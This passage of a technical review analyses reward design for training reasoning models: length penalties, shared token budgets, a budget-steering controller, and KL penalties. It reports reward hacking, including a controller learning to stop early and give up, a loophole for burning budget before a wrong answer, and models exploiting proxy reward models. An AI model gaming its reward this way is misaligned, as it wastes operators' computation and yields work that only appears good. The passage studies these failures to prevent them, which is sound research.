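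The relative scores stay bounded as the lengths in a group become similar, because the standard deviation shrinks at the same rate as the differences from the mean. Lee and colleagues also claim that the scores grow without limit, but in their groups of 16 no score can exceed about 3.9. They report that all eight methods with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one in six of the others. They tested weights as small as 0.01 on wrong answers, but those runs are hard to interpret because the printed formula penalises short wrong answers while the text describes a penalty on long ones.

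ACOER gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers. It raises the weight of the bonus by 2 percent at a time while accuracy holds, and cuts it by 5 percent when accuracy drops by more than 2 points. It also measures length against a running average of recent correct answers, which keeps the bonus from growing as answers get shorter. Accuracy on the hardest level of MATH-500 still fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent. The evidence comes from one small model and few repeated runs.

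### A shared budget

A hard limit on total tokens avoids the need to penalize each one. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a model three problems at once with a total of 5,120 tokens, and rewarded correct answers in the required format. Using more tokens on the first problem leaves fewer for the other two, but the reward includes no penalty for length within the limit.

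The habit carried over to single problems. A model with 4 billion parameters used 16 to 32 percent fewer tokens on five maths tests, and its accuracy rose on all of them. The largest gain, 13.3 points on AIME25, is four of the test's 30 questions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters used 40 to 63 percent fewer tokens. Its accuracy rose on three tests but fell by 6.7 points on AIME25 and 3.8 on MATH-500, which contradicts the paper's claim that accuracy consistently held or improved. Yang and colleagues also conclude that limits are fundamentally better than penalties because penalties make training collapse, yet L1 and ACOER both used a length term and their training did not collapse.

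### A controller that steers the reasoning

In *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) leave the reasoning model unchanged and train a second model to steer it. Before each paragraph of reasoning, this controller receives the work so far and the percentage of the token budget remaining. It chooses one of seven strategies, such as planning, exploring an alternative, checking or concluding, and writes a short opening phrase, such as "Wait, let me verify" for a check. The reasoning model continues from that phrase.

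The controller learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. For the imitation stage, the researchers took reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and used another language model to label the strategy and opening phrase of each step. They also rescaled the budgets in these examples so that some ended with the budget used up and others with up to 40 percent left.

Penalizing only budget overruns would have rewarded giving up when success was unlikely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty is half the fraction by which the controller exceeds its budget. An attempt that exceeds the budget by 60 percent and succeeds with probability p then earns p − 0.3 on average. Stopping immediately with a wrong answer earns 0, so it scores better whenever p is below 0.3.

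The reward that Xia and colleagues used is

R = 1 + α min(b, 0) for a right answer, and −α|b| for a wrong one,

with α = 0.5. A right answer loses reward only for overspending, but a wrong answer also loses reward for unspent budget.

| Outcome | Overspending penalty alone | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 60% of budget left | 1 | 1 |
| Right, 60% over budget | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, 90% of budget left | 0 | −0.45 |
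| Wrong, budget exactly used | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 60% over budget | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Stopping almost at once now scores worse than a long attempt, even if the long attempt has no chance of success. The penalties do not apply within 10 percent of the budget, so a controller with a 10,000-token budget can use between 9,000 and 11,000 tokens without losing reward. The researchers also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so α keeps its effect when every attempt fails.

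This reward also has a loophole. When the controller cannot answer a question correctly, it earns the most reward by using up the budget on useless work before giving a wrong answer. The budget limits the wasted computation, but the operator still pays for it.

The researchers trained the controller with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and then used it with other models. AIME24 is from an earlier year of the same competition as AIME25. The token counts include the controller's own tokens.

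| Reasoning model | AIME24 alone | AIME24 steered | MATH-500 alone | MATH-500 steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5B | 28.0%, 16,776 | 36.7%, 10,417 | 83.6%, 5,428 | 82.8%, 2,532 |
| DeepSeek, 7B | 51.3%, 13,031 | 60.0%, 8,200 | 92.6%, 4,339 | 85.2%, 1,866 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0%, 14,880 | 73.3%, 11,198 | 97.2%, 5,474 | 95.2%, 3,448 |

Steering helped the DeepSeek models on hard questions but slightly reduced the stronger Qwen model's accuracy. It also lowered the 7B model's score on MATH-500 by 7.4 points. The researchers chose the budget for each result from a range they had tried on the same test, which may have inflated the figures.

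Token counts overstate some of the savings because each token from the 4-billion-parameter controller takes more computation than a token from the smallest reasoning model. The researchers estimate that the steered system used 74 percent of the original computation with the two larger models and 99 percent with the smallest.

An ablation, which tests a method with one part removed, gives direct evidence of the incentive to give up. These results are for the 7B model on AIME24.

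| Budget | Imitation only | Reward without the underspending penalty | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,998 | 38.0%, 5,403 | 38.0%, 4,549 | 42.7%, 5,451 |
| 9,997 | 56.7%, 8,693 | 46.7%, 5,550 | 60.0%, 8,200 |
| 12,497 | 59.3%, 10,174 | 42.0%, 5,814 | 58.0%, 10,012 |

Without the underspending penalty, the controller stopped at about 5,500 tokens even when its budget was twice that. At the two larger budgets, it performed worse after this training than after imitation alone. The full reward corrected this but added little else, since imitation had already produced most of the token savings.

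In other ablations, removing the rescaled budgets from the imitation data led the controller to use over 11,000 tokens even when its budget was 2,499. Replacing the remaining-budget figure with a random percentage limited accuracy to 34.7 percent, and the controller used about 5,000 tokens regardless of its real budget. Replacing the controller's phrases with a standard phrase for each strategy lowered the imitation-trained controller's accuracy from 56.7 to 49.3 percent at a budget of 9,997.

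### Drift from the starting model

Language-model training often includes a penalty on how far the model moves from its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the objective as the average of the reward minus

β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the starting one, and β is the weight. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the answers y that the trained model writes. If the reference model uses an exploit 1 percent of the time and the trained model uses it half the time, the divergence is about 1.6. It is zero when the two models behave identically, however long or complicated their answers are.

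Training algorithms often estimate the penalty token by token. If they add up the estimates, a longer answer can incur a larger penalty merely for being longer. *LenGuard-GPC* (2026) reports this bias in a related KL-based score and warns that the bias may push a model towards answers without reasoning. The version of GRPO that Peng and colleagues describe avoids the problem by dividing by the number of tokens.

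The best policy under a KL penalty has a simple formula, which *GARDO* (2025) applies to image generators:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where R is the proxy reward. Suppose the reference model uses an exploit 1 percent of the time and behaves honestly otherwise, and the exploit earns 1 more than honest behaviour. The best policy then uses the exploit 7 percent of the time at β = 0.5, 60 percent at β = 0.2 and 99.6 percent at β = 0.1.

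The same formula would hold back an excellent solution that the reference model rarely produces. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the more general point that the penalty limits how much a model changes but not in which direction. The penalty keeps hacking rare only if the reference model rarely hacks and the permitted drift is small.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models on proxy reward models and scored them with a larger "gold" reward model. As a model drifted from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Adding a KL penalty, which penalizes this drift, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, so its effect resembled stopping the training early.

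Later work has found that the result depends on the course of training as well as the policy's final distance from the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) examines reference resets, in which the current model periodically becomes the new reference. By the formula above, each stage multiplies the odds by exp(R/β) again, so two stages at β = 0.2 have the same best policy as one stage at β = 0.1. In the paper's experiments, the proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper attributes the difference to how training proceeds, which the formula does not describe because it gives only the final optimum.

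*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a poor reference model caps performance, while lowering β to avoid this lets the model exploit the proxy again. Some recent reasoning models are trained without the KL penalty. According to *UloRL* (2025), which also omits it, DAPO removed the KL term and added a penalty on overlong answers.
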